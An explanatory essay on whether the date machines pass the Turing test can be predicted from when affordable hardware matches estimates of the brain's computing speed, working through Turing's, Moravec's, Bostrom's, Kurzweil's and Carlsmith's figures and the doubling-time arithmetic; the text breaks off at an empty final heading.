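# Should the date at which machines pass the Turing test be tied to hardware matching the human brain's computing speed?

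## Turing's 1950 forecast and the three ways of dating machine intelligence

The Turing test is a text conversation in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. The machine passes if judges cannot do so reliably. The English mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in a 1950 paper, where he guessed that a machine would do well at it in about fifty years. Some later forecasters estimate how fast a computer would have to run to do what a brain does, work out when a computer that fast will be cheap, and expect machine intelligence at about that date. Others think that researchers lack the right program, and that nobody can predict from hardware prices when someone will think of it. A third way is to date machine intelligence by when people begin to speak of machines as thinking.

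### The test

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a game for three people. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and has to say which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He substituted this question for "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

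Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, take their standard for passing from Turing's game between a man and a woman. A machine passes if interrogators do no better against it than they do in that game. They also count three versions of the game in Turing's writings: a chess-playing version from 1948, the three-player conversation from 1950, and a 1952 suggestion that a jury might question a single contestant, human or computer. Turing gave no benchmark for the 1952 version. The choice of rules affects the date, since present-day language models have passed under some rules and failed under others.

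Turing may not have wanted anyone to run the game. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, interprets it as a thought experiment, partly because Turing kept changing the conditions and the players. But Turing also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment, a remark Gonçalves takes as rhetoric. Whatever Turing intended, checking a forecast that names a year requires some event, and a run of the game is the obvious one.

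### Measures of computing

The older measure of computer speed is MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary step of a program. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) used MIPS for both machines and brains. More recent work mostly uses FLOP/s. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is how many a computer performs each second.

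There is no fixed conversion between the two, and MIPS is itself a rough measure. Anders Sandberg, writing alongside Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, warned that a MIPS figure depends heavily on the benchmark and the processor design. Moravec answered that the standard benchmarks usually agree to better than a factor of two. That is close enough for comparing ordinary computers, but Sandberg was concerned with comparing very different systems, where he expected only order-of-magnitude precision.

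A computing speed also leaves out how much computation it takes to train a model, which matters a great deal for modern AI. Engineers train a model by running it on a very large number of examples and adjusting its internal settings until its answers improve, and they put it to use only afterward. Training compute is the total number of operations that go into producing the model, and inference compute is the number the finished model uses when it answers. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives the example of an image-recognition model that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. A chip performing 10^14 FLOP/s could classify the picture in a ten-thousandth of a second but would need more than a day to do the training.

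So a computer may be fast enough to run a program but too slow to produce it. Moravec recognized this in 1998. He expected manufacturers to do the training on large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as any that would fit in a robot, and then copy the results into many cheaper machines. His dates refer to those cheaper machines.

### What Turing predicted

Turing made two predictions. The first was that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He defined storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states a machine can be in, so the figure is in binary digits, and 10^9 of them is 125 megabytes.

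An interrogator who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so with his figure of 70 per cent Turing was forecasting a machine that still loses more often than it wins but fools people in at least three games out of ten. Temtsin and colleagues object to later experimenters who used this figure as a pass mark. It was Turing's guess about how far machines would have come by 2000, and his standard for success was the comparison with the human game.

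He gave several other figures for storage, and together they show how large a step he was expecting.

| Store | Capacity in binary digits, from Turing |
|---|---|
| The Manchester computer of 1950 | about 165,000 |
| Practicable with the techniques of 1950 | 10^7 |
| Enough, in his view, to play the game satisfactorily | 10^9 |
| *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, 11th edition | 2 × 10^9 |
| The human brain, range of estimates | 10^10 to 10^15 |

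The machine Turing had in mind needed about six thousand times the storage of the Manchester computer, but only a hundred times what he thought engineers could already build. It also needed less storage than even the lowest estimate of the brain's capacity. Turing favoured the lower estimates, and he supposed that the brain uses most of its capacity to retain visual impressions and very little for the higher kinds of thinking. A player in a typed conversation doesn't need those impressions. Turing added that he had in mind a game against a blind man.

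Turing was even less concerned about speed, writing that it was probably unnecessary to make the machines any faster. The parts of a computer that could be regarded as analogues of nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells themselves, which left a margin to cover losses of speed elsewhere. This is the weakest step in the forecast. Nerve cells work all at once, and Carlsmith puts their number at about 10^11, so a fast part that does the work of a thousand of them in turn still leaves nearly all of them without a substitute. That margin would be enough only if the imitation game uses a tiny fraction of the brain or a program can get the same result by a shorter route. Turing believed the first of these but had no measurement to support it.

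Turing wrote that "the problem is mainly one of programming". Engineering would have to advance too, but he thought it unlikely to fall short. He estimated that about sixty workers, working steadily for fifty years at his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, might finish the job if nothing went into the waste-paper basket. Sixty workers each writing 1,000 digits a day, 365 days a year, would produce 1.1 × 10^9 digits in fifty years, almost exactly the storage he had allowed. He was therefore estimating the work of filling the whole store by hand, with no days off and no mistakes.

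Turing thought a quicker method was desirable, and the rest of the paper is largely about one. He proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it, instead of writing one for an adult mind. He hoped that a child's brain contained little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the first program would be short and teaching would supply the rest. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another, much as evolution does but with more intelligence in the selection. Turing had tried teaching a simple machine of this sort by rewards and punishments, but he admitted that the experiment was not really a success. Modern developers divide the task similarly, writing a fairly compact learning program and leaving most of the content to training.

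Turing's second prediction was that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He did not say that this change would follow from a machine's success in the game, and he gave no number for checking the prediction.

### Three theses about the date

Turing said a computer would need enough storage, enough speed and a suitable program to play the imitation game. Later forecasters have disagreed about which of these is scarce, and later writers have also developed his remark about how opinion would change.

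The *hardware thesis* is the view that machine intelligence arrives roughly when affordable computers reach brain-equivalent speed, the speed that would be enough, by someone's estimate, to reproduce what a human brain does. Moravec put that speed at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, and expected home computers to reach it before 2030. By his estimate, the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain, but he saw no reason for anyone to use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. He therefore tied his forecast to machines costing about $1,000. The inventor Ray Kurzweil allowed more time for software. Dettmers (2015) reports that he predicted brain-like computing power for 2020 and human-like AI for 2030. The thesis is right if machines pass the Turing test within a few years of affordable computers reaching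 brain-equivalent speed, and if they would have passed later had computers stopped getting cheaper. It is wrong if a machine passes long before then on much slower hardware, or if none passes for decades afterward. Moravec was forecasting machines that match people at everything, including walking and handling objects, whereas the Turing test requires only typed conversation. An early pass would therefore count against a hardware date for the test without refuting his larger forecast.

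The *algorithm thesis* is the view that methods and knowledge, more than raw speed, decide when machine intelligence arrives. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, held an extreme form of it. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) gave his opinion that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough, if only people had known how to program them. Moravec recalled that AI laboratories spent most of the 1970s using a computer that ran at just under 1 MIPS. If McCarthy meant that sort of machine, the two men differed by a factor of about a hundred million over how much speed intelligence needs. McCarthy said that most researchers believed new fundamental ideas were necessary, and he concluded that nobody could predict when human-level intelligence would come. The thesis is right if success follows a discovery rather than a fall in the price of computing, and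 if researchers can then use the discovery to get the same performance from older, slower computers. Its weakness is that a believer can explain any delay by saying that nobody has had the necessary idea yet. Testing the thesis requires a measure of algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that allows the same performance with less computing.

The *cultural adoption thesis* is the view that the milestone is reached when ordinary usage and educated opinion treat machines as thinking. Turing did not use the name, which is applied here to his second prediction and its descendants. The thesis would be tested by how people talk and what they tell pollsters, not by laboratory results. Turing, however, opened his paper by calling it absurd to answer "Can machines think?" with a Gallup poll. He predicted a change in language but did not treat that change as the milestone itself. The thesis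 still finds some support in a 1948 remark, quoted by Gonçalves, in which Turing held that whether we regard a thing as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing. If so, opinion could change while the machines stay the same, or lag well behind improvements in them. Moravec expected the engineers who know a robot's mechanism best to be the last to admit that it has a mind, although he thought the presence of minds in machines would eventually be self-evident.

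### Necessary, sufficient or merely predictive

People who argue about the hardware thesis are often defending or attacking different claims. The thesis may be that brain-equivalent speed is *necessary* for passing the test, that it is *sufficient*, or only that it is a good *predictor* of the date. Evidence that refutes one of these claims can leave the others unaffected.

A single machine that passes the Turing test with less than the brain's computing speed would refute the claim that such speed is necessary. The computer scientist Włodzisław Duch, in the same commentary as Hanson, granted that speed was "just one necessary condition" and complained that Moravec had neglected the proper structure of an intelligent machine. Duch may have granted too much, because studying the brain can show that a certain amount of computing is enough for thought but cannot easily show that less would fail.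 Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, compares the problem to planning a bridge when you have seen only one. You can count the old bridge's bricks to learn how many are enough, but not how few a better designer would need.

The claim that brain-equivalent hardware is sufficient has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a computer as fast as the brain could pass the test *if it had the right program*. Most people in this debate accept that, but it gives no date. Dan Clemmensen, another of Moravec's commentators, guessed in 1998 that adding less than $6,000 of reprogrammable chips to a good desktop machine could match the power of the chess computer Deep Blue. If he was right, he said, the hardware for human-level AI already existed and the rest was "merely" a small matter of programming. The "merely" was a joke, because the programming is the difficult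 part. To forecast a date, one needs the strong form, in which the program follows soon after the hardware. If computers that fast existed for years without passing, that would count against the strong form.

When Hanson pressed him, Moravec took the predictive position. He agreed that other bottlenecks would appear if someone handed enormous computers to a few researchers overnight, but he thought that under the circumstances of the time computer power was "the pacing factor for AI". In a small model he used to illustrate this, a thousand researchers each have a 100-MIPS computer, full AI needs 10^8 MIPS, and the cost of computing halves every year. The gap is a factor of a million, or about twenty doublings, so they succeed in year 20. Dismissing half of them and spending the savings on computers for the rest would make the hardware ready in year 19. Keeping only ten, with a supercomputer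 each, would make it ready in year 14.

Moravec doubted that the ten could do it, because he thought progress takes a great deal of trial and error and ten people make too few attempts. That is a large concession, since the date in his model now depends on how many people are working and how quickly they learn, as well as on the price of a computer. Hanson replied that the model was unfinished without a formula for how the rate of successful trials varies with computing power and the number of researchers. Without such a formula, hardware might predict the date well only as long as money, people and ideas happened to grow along with it.

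Training gives the predictive claim a better foundation than Moravec's model did. As Carlsmith points out, training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. Cheaper computing can therefore help produce the missing program sooner, so hardware and software are no longer separate obstacles. But this depends on the total computation a developer uses over a whole training run, and the speed of a $1,000 machine is at best a proxy for that total.

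## Calculating the computing speed of the human brain

Any forecast based on hardware requires a figure for the brain's computing speed. Researchers estimate it in two main ways. The first is to take a piece of nervous tissue whose work a computer already does, find out how much computing that work takes, and scale up to the whole brain. The second is to count the signals that pass between nerve cells and assume a certain number of computer operations for each. Moravec used the first method and got 10^14 instructions per second. Other estimates run from about 10^12 to 10^21, and much of the disagreement comes from a few easily identified assumptions.

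### Moravec's calculation from the retina

Moravec started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Physiologists understood it better than most of the nervous system, and robot vision programs did similar work. About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the brain. Each one carries signals about a small patch of the image, marking a difference in brightness from one point to the next (an edge) or from one moment to the next (motion). Moravec estimated that the retina processes about ten images a second in this way, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or motion. The rest is multiplication:

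- Retina: 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- Brain: 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

The figure of 100,000 is Moravec's ratio of the brain's volume, 1,500 cubic centimetres, to the retina's. He thought the strength of the chess computer Deep Blue supported the result.

Dividing 10^14 instructions a second among the brain's 100 billion neurons gives each neuron 1,000. Moravec admitted that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. His estimate assumed very efficient programs that would imitate what a group of about a thousand neurons does together, without imitating each one. Copying the brain neuron by neuron would require a faster machine. Summarizing the same argument in *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) rated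 the brain at 100 million MIPS "of efficient computation".

To estimate the brain's memory, Moravec assumed that each synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, holds one byte. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, so its memory would be 100 million megabytes. That is one megabyte for each MIPS, and Moravec noted that computers had had the same ratio throughout their history. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because he picked the byte as a convenient round figure. Later estimates that Carlsmith collected range from a quarter of a bit per synapse to at least 4.7 bits. Even a quarter of a bit would give the brain about 25,000 times the 125 megabytes that Turing thought enough for the imitation game.

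### Scaling by volume, neurons or synapses

Moravec's ratio of 100,000 depends on the size of the retina, which he gave as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, whose measurements Carlsmith cites, put the area at 25 square centimetres and the average thickness at 0.16 millimetres, which gives a volume of 0.4 cubic centimetres. At that volume, the brain is about 4,000 times as large as the retina, and Moravec's method gives 4 million MIPS instead of 100 million.

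Sandberg, who commented on the paper alongside Hanson, objected to using volume at all. The retina has to be a thin sheet, while the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing in the same space. He preferred to count neurons, and estimated that the brain has 10^11 to 10^12 of them. The retina has about 10^8, so the brain is equivalent to 1,000 to 10,000 retinas. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small.

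But his own numbers imply the opposite. Between 1,000 and 10,000 retinas at 1,000 MIPS each make 10^6 to 10^7 MIPS, which is ten to a hundred times less than Moravec's 10^8. Moravec did not mention the error in his reply. Carlsmith, who scaled up the same retina figure in several ways, also got the lower range when he scaled by neuron count.

| Basis for scaling | How many retinas make a brain | Operations per second for the brain |
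|---|---|---|
| Volume or mass | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 |

In his reply, printed with the comments by Sandberg and Hanson, Moravec defended using brain volume to estimate computing speed. He argued that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice as large, using the same amount of material and energy. He therefore expected brains to maximize computing per unit of volume rather than per neuron. One neuron with ten thousand synapses might do as much computing as 50 neurons with 50 synapses each.

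Moravec's estimate implies that an average brain neuron performs 1,000 instructions a second, a hundred times as many as a retinal neuron. Synapse counts give this some support. Sarpeshkar estimated that the retina has about a billion synapses, or ten per neuron, whereas neurons in the brain average 1,000 to 10,000. If computing is proportional to the number of synapses, Moravec's hundredfold difference is at the low end of the right range. This seems a better defence of his estimate than the argument from volume, although Carlsmith was not sure where Sarpeshkar's count came from.

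Moravec agreed that the retina is atypical. Because vision is important and the retina has to be very thin, he thought evolution may have packed more computing into it than into ordinary nervous tissue, which would make 10^14 too high. But the retina also has to let light through, and he thought tissue without that constraint may have evolved better designs, in which case 10^14 is too low.

### Counting signals instead

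Sandberg also made an estimate that doesn't use the retina. He took the cortex to have about 30 billion cells, in columns of about 100 neurons, each representing a single unit of thought. That makes around 10^8 columns. If each column connects to 1 per cent of the others, there are 10^14 links. At 100 spikes a second per link (a spike is the brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends), the total is 10^16 spikes a second. At one instruction per spike, this is 10^10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

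The result is sensitive to small changes. Thirty billion divided by 100 is 3 × 10^8 columns. Because the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, rounding down to 10^8 makes the number of links nine times smaller.

In the same exchange as Hanson, Moravec objected to the method itself. He argued that a system's structure makes a huge difference to how much useful computation comes out of each switching event, and that the final result matters, "not the fuss in doing it". Carlsmith gives an example that supports him. The V100, a graphics chip popular for AI work, has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one operation per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10^19 operations a second. The chip delivers about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be too high by a factor of 200,000.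 Nobody knows whether counting synapses leads to a similar mistake about the brain.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Bostrom used both methods and treated the results as two ends of a range. For the upper end, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, which gives 2.5 × 10^17, and rounded this to 10^17 operations per second. For the lower end, he took Moravec's 10^14. He thought the true value might be far below the upper figure because large pools of neurons often have to fire together to make a signal stand out from the noise, which a computer would not need to do. He also saw no reason why the retina should be more redundant than the cortex, which made him more willing to trust Moravec's extrapolation.

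Carlsmith collects several of Kurzweil's published estimates. In 1999 Kurzweil multiplied 10^14 connections by 200 calculations a second per connection and got 2 × 10^16. In 2005 he gave two estimates based on the functions of particular brain regions: 10^14 from software that locates sounds, and 10^15 from a simulation of part of the cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and helps control movement. He also gave an upper figure of 10^19 for simulating an individual's personality, allowing 1,000 calculations for every signal at a synapse.

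The larger counts often depend on a doubtful firing rate. Bostrom assumed 100 signals a second at each synapse and Kurzweil 200. Some neurons can fire that fast, but the brain could not supply enough energy for all of them to do so. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Lennie that the average neuron in the cortex fires only about 0.16 times a second, and that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith therefore works with 0.1 to 1 spike a second. Putting that range into Bostrom's multiplication gives 2.5 × 10^14 to 2.5 × 10^15 and removes most of the gap between his two figures. Sandberg's 100 spikes a second are easier to defend, since they come from a column of 100 neurons rather than a single cell.

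### The microtubule objection

Counting spikes leaves out anything that neurons compute internally. Paul Hughes, another commentator in the exchange with Hanson, thought neurons might compute a great deal this way, and asked why Moravec still treated them as simple on/off switches. He suggested that networks of microtubules, the protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton, might take part in the brain's computation. If they do, he said, Moravec would have to raise his estimates at least a hundredfold.

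Moravec replied that his comparison starts with the retina as a working whole, not with neurons. The retina detects edges and motion at a million places about ten times a second, and a 1,000-MIPS computer can do much the same with a high-definition television picture. If microtubules help the retina do this, the comparison already includes their contribution. That is a good answer for the retina, but extending it to the brain requires assuming that microtubules do no more for neurons elsewhere than for those in the eye. Moravec assumed this when he took the retina to be representative of other nervous tissue.

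Duch rejected the objection altogether because he saw no evidence that microtubules have anything to do with computation in the brain. He said the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the electrical behaviour of a neuron's membrane, already describes neurons in a dish very well without treating them as on/off switches. He also pointed out that all animal and plant cells have microtubules, so Hughes would need to explain why our minds depend so much on our brains.

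Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose made a related proposal, that the brain thinks using quantum states maintained by microtubules, but Bostrom dismissed it as implausible. If microtubules do compute, though, Hughes's two orders of magnitude may be far too few. Carlsmith mentions a 2006 estimate by Tuszynski, based on counting microtubules' possible states, of 10^21 FLOP/s, which is ten million times Moravec's figure.

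### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his 2020 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and consulted more than thirty experts. He used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to perform any cognitive task that the brain can.

Carlsmith relied most on what he calls the mechanistic method, a more careful version of counting signals. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spike a second, between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes arrive every second. In the simplest model, a spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by a set amount, which takes one FLOP. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOPs per spike, enough to cover the way a spike's effect rises and fades and several theories of how synapses change during learning. This gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. A simulation must also work out when each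 neuron fires. Simple models of firing need about 100 FLOP/s per neuron, and a Hodgkin–Huxley model needs about a million. For 10^11 neurons, that is also 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith added almost nothing for the brain's other signals, such as hormones that spread through the tissue, because most of them are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes. He treated glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, much the same way. They are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron.

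This range could be too low or too high. Carlsmith counted computation only for synapses that receive a spike. Updating every synapse a thousand times a second would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, even at one FLOP per update. Beniaguev and colleagues, whose 2020 work he discusses, needed a seven-layer artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed model of a single cortical neuron. Running one such network for every neuron in the brain would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gave this result little weight because it was new, it aimed at very exact prediction, and a smaller network might have done as well. He also cites evidence that the range could be too high: about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons, in which case modelling every cell is wasteful.

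Research on the roundworm *C. elegans* shows how hard it is to choose between these models. The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet as of 2020, no simulated worm behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Carlsmith thought the main obstacle was that researchers did not know enough about what the neurons do, rather than a shortage of computing power.

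Carlsmith's functional method is Moravec's approach with newer evidence. Moravec had allowed only for detecting edges and motion, but the retina also anticipates movement, adapts to changes in light and suppresses vision while the eyes jump from one point to another. Two research groups have trained neural networks to predict the signals that leave the retina. Carlsmith calculated that these networks need roughly 10^7 to 10^8 FLOP/s for each nerve fibre, compared with Moravec's 1,000 instructions per second. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith considered this only weak evidence for a higher figure, because the networks reproduce individual spikes, which may be much more detail than the brain's tasks require, and because nobody had tried to find the smallest network that would work.

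Carlsmith also compared the brain's visual areas with an image-recognition program that needs about 10^10 FLOP/s to classify ten pictures a second. His estimates ranged from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, depending on what share of the visual cortex he assumed does similar work and how much better he assumed human vision is. He compared the exercise to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" and had little confidence in these guesses.

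The other two methods don't involve modelling neurons. Landauer's principle in physics sets the minimum energy that any device must give off when it erases one bit of information. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. To turn this into a limit on FLOP/s, Carlsmith had to assume that one FLOP is enough to replace whatever the brain does each time it erases a bit. Several of the physicists and computer scientists he consulted thought so, mainly because neurons are very wasteful by this standard. A typical spike gives off more than ten billion times the minimum energy for one bit. But the assumption is a judgement about how brains work and doesn't follow from the physics alone.

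The communication method, which Carlsmith explored only briefly, compares how fast brains and computers move information. By one rough estimate, the V100 chip moves data at least as fast as the brain does, which might suggest that the brain computes no faster than the chip's 10^14 FLOP/s. But matching the brain's memory would take thousands of V100s, so a comparison based on memory would give a much higher figure. The research group AI Impacts used the ratio of communication to computation in eight supercomputers and got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

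Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and he put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10 per cent. Both are subjective probabilities. He warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured lower figures than their colleagues. His central figure is about ten times Moravec's, but the conversion between instructions and FLOPs is too imprecise for that difference to be very meaningful.

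### Why the estimates still differ

The widest disagreements are about how much biological detail a computer would have to copy. In 2008, ten years after Sandberg commented on Moravec, he and Bostrom studied what it would take to emulate a brain. Carlsmith reports that their estimates ranged from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10^43 for one that follows single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to require between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s.

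| Estimate | What it counts | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1998 | The work of the retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Spikes between columns of the cortex | 10^16 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The retina (low) and signals at synapses (high) | 10^14 to 10^17 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Calculations at each connection | 2 × 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The work of particular regions | 10^14 to 10^15 |
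| Carlsmith, 2020 | Spikes, firing and learning | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Tuszynski, 2006 | States of microtubules | 10^21 |

Dettmers also arrived at about 10^21 FLOP/s in 2015, by including computation in the branches through which neurons receive signals. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom gave another high estimate, about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, for simulating the whole brain at the level of detail planned by the Blue Brain project. That project planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in great detail on a computer performing 22.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or about 2.3 × 10^9 FLOP/s per neuron. Bostrom's estimate looks too low by a factor of ten, since at that rate the 10^11 neurons in his original paper would need 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

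Bostrom said a successful simulation would give "hard evidence of an upper bound" on the computing needed for human intelligence. The true requirement could be far lower, because the simulation might include many details that don't affect what the brain can do.

### What a figure for the brain can establish

For brain-like processing, a computer needs not only enough speed and the right program but also enough memory, and connections fast enough to keep its processors busy. Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich, who built a large brain simulation, could not store the strengths of all its synapses because that would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so the program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

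A machine may also be able to hold a conversation without the speed that would suffice for everything a brain does, since the brain also has to see, move and keep its balance. In rare cases, people have no cerebellum, which normally holds about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons, and doctors have reported that a few of them have nearly normal intelligence. However, leaving the cerebellum out of the calculation would lower the estimate by less than its share of neurons suggests, because it accounts for only about a tenth of the brain's volume and energy use.

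Doing the same task in another way might reduce the computation needed even more. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head takes an enormous number of spikes, while a computer does it in one operation. Language is a harder case, because people are good at it and may use their brains efficiently for it. In a 2019 estimate that Carlsmith quotes but did not check, Eric Drexler put the computation a Google system needed to translate a sentence a second, at close to human quality, at about 10^11 FLOP/s. He supposed that this matched about 1 per cent of the brain's capacity, which would put the whole brain at 10^13. The 1 per cent is a guess, but the 10^11 is firmer, and it shows that a computer can do at least one demanding language task with a thousandth of Moravec's figure. Translation is still a much narrower task than answering whatever a judge chooses to ask.

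Forecasters must also consider whether anyone could find a program that needs so little computing. Moravec's 10^14 requires software that does the work of a thousand neurons without simulating each one. Bostrom pointed out that, unless researchers could build such modules separately, they might learn how to simplify them only after building a complete artificial brain neuron by neuron. In that case the first machine would need a computing speed closer to his upper figure, and the lower figure would apply to later, more efficient versions. Bostrom expected researchers to find at least some of the savings earlier.

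These figures also leave out training. For learning, Carlsmith's estimate includes only the computing needed to imitate synapses as they change in a working brain. But an adult brain has had years of experience, and evolution shaped its starting structure. To estimate training compute, a forecaster has to decide how long the learning takes, how much computing it uses at each moment and how much of evolution's work programmers must repeat.

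## Dating machine intelligence by the falling price of computing

A forecaster who has settled on a speed for the brain needs two more numbers to get a date. One is the price at which a machine becomes worth using in place of a person. The other is the doubling time, which is how long the computing that a fixed sum buys takes to double. The rest is arithmetic. Divide the brain's speed by the speed that the chosen price buys today, work out how many doublings make up the difference, and multiply by the doubling time:

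date = starting year + doubling time × log₂(brain-equivalent speed ÷ speed available now at that price)

### Moravec's figures worked through

Moravec used a price of $1,000 and estimated that an individual AI program had 500 MIPS of computing power available in 1998. His estimate for the brain, 100 million MIPS, is 200,000 times as large, or about 17.6 doublings.

Computer capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. Starting from 1998, a doubling time of 12 months gives a date of 2016, 18 months gives 2024, and 24 months gives 2033.

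His published forecast was the 2020s, later than the fastest of these rates would give. He expected chips of more than 100,000 MIPS within about a decade. A further thousandfold increase, or ten doublings, could then take the remaining twenty years or so before his deadline of 2030, so the forecast had some slack.

The starting figure is uncertain because the computers that ran AI programs did not all cost $1,000. If a typical one cost $4,000, then $1,000 bought only 125 MIPS, and the calculation needs two more doublings.

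The price chosen for the machine makes a bigger difference. In the model Moravec sketched for Hanson, a researcher costs $100,000 a year. An employer paying that much might spend far more than $1,000 on a machine that could do the same work. Raising the price to $100,000 removes 6.6 doublings. At 18 months per doubling, that moves the date from 2024 to 2014.

### Why a wrong figure for the brain hardly moves the date

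Estimates of the brain's speed differ enormously, but the formula uses only the logarithm of the estimate. The table repeats the calculation for several estimates, starting from 500 MIPS in 1998.

| Brain-equivalent speed, operations per second | Doublings needed | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 11.0 | 2009 | 2014 | 2020 |
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 17.6 | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
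| 10^16 | 24.3 | 2022 | 2034 | 2047 |
| 10^21 | 40.9 | 2039 | 2059 | 2080 |

If Moravec's figure is a hundred times too low, the date comes 6.6 doublings later, or 7 to 13 years. Bostrom made the same point about his own upper estimate, where a tenfold increase would add only three to five years. The method is attractive because a hundredfold error, which would ruin most calculations, delays the date by only about a decade.

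Kurzweil took this argument furthest in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He wrote that if his estimate of the brain's computing speed was a thousand times too low, the delay would be only about eight years. A millionfold error would mean a delay of about fifteen years, and a billionfold error about twenty-one. These delays are short because he assumed very fast growth in computing. A factor of a thousand is ten doublings, so eight years allows less than ten months for each. At one doubling every two years, a thousandfold error would mean a delay of twenty years, and a billionfold error sixty.

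The formula does not similarly reduce the effect of a mistake about the doubling time. Over 17.6 doublings, adding six months to each delays the predicted date by almost nine years. With annual doubling, a hundredfold error about the brain's computing speed would shift the date by less than seven years.

The formula also has no term for software, so this robustness applies only to the hardware date. Kurzweil calculated an eight-year delay to the Singularity, his name for a vast expansion of human intelligence through merger with machines. The Singularity depends on software as well as hardware, so eight years is too short a delay unless the software is certain to be ready in time.

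### How long the doubling could last

People usually justify the doubling time by citing Moore's law, which has more than one version. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted that it would double every two years from then on. Neither statement is about speed or price. The relevant version for forecasting is Bostrom's, which uses the name for growth in the computing power that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. He proposed it because designers might find ways to add power without shrinking the circuits.

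Moravec was confident that growth in computing power would continue, mainly because engineers had wrongly predicted its end before. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were about 3 micrometres across, experienced engineers wrote articles arguing that components could not get much smaller because of heat, stray electrons and the wavelength of the light that prints the circuits. Progress sped up instead. When similar articles appeared in 1996, Moravec answered that laboratories already had replacement technologies, including switches that exploit quantum interference and work better as they shrink.

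Bostrom was more careful, and thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years. Computers might well keep improving at the same rate after 2012, but forecasters could no longer use the law to argue that they would. Moravec's date was more than a decade past that limit.

### Moravec's earlier forecast

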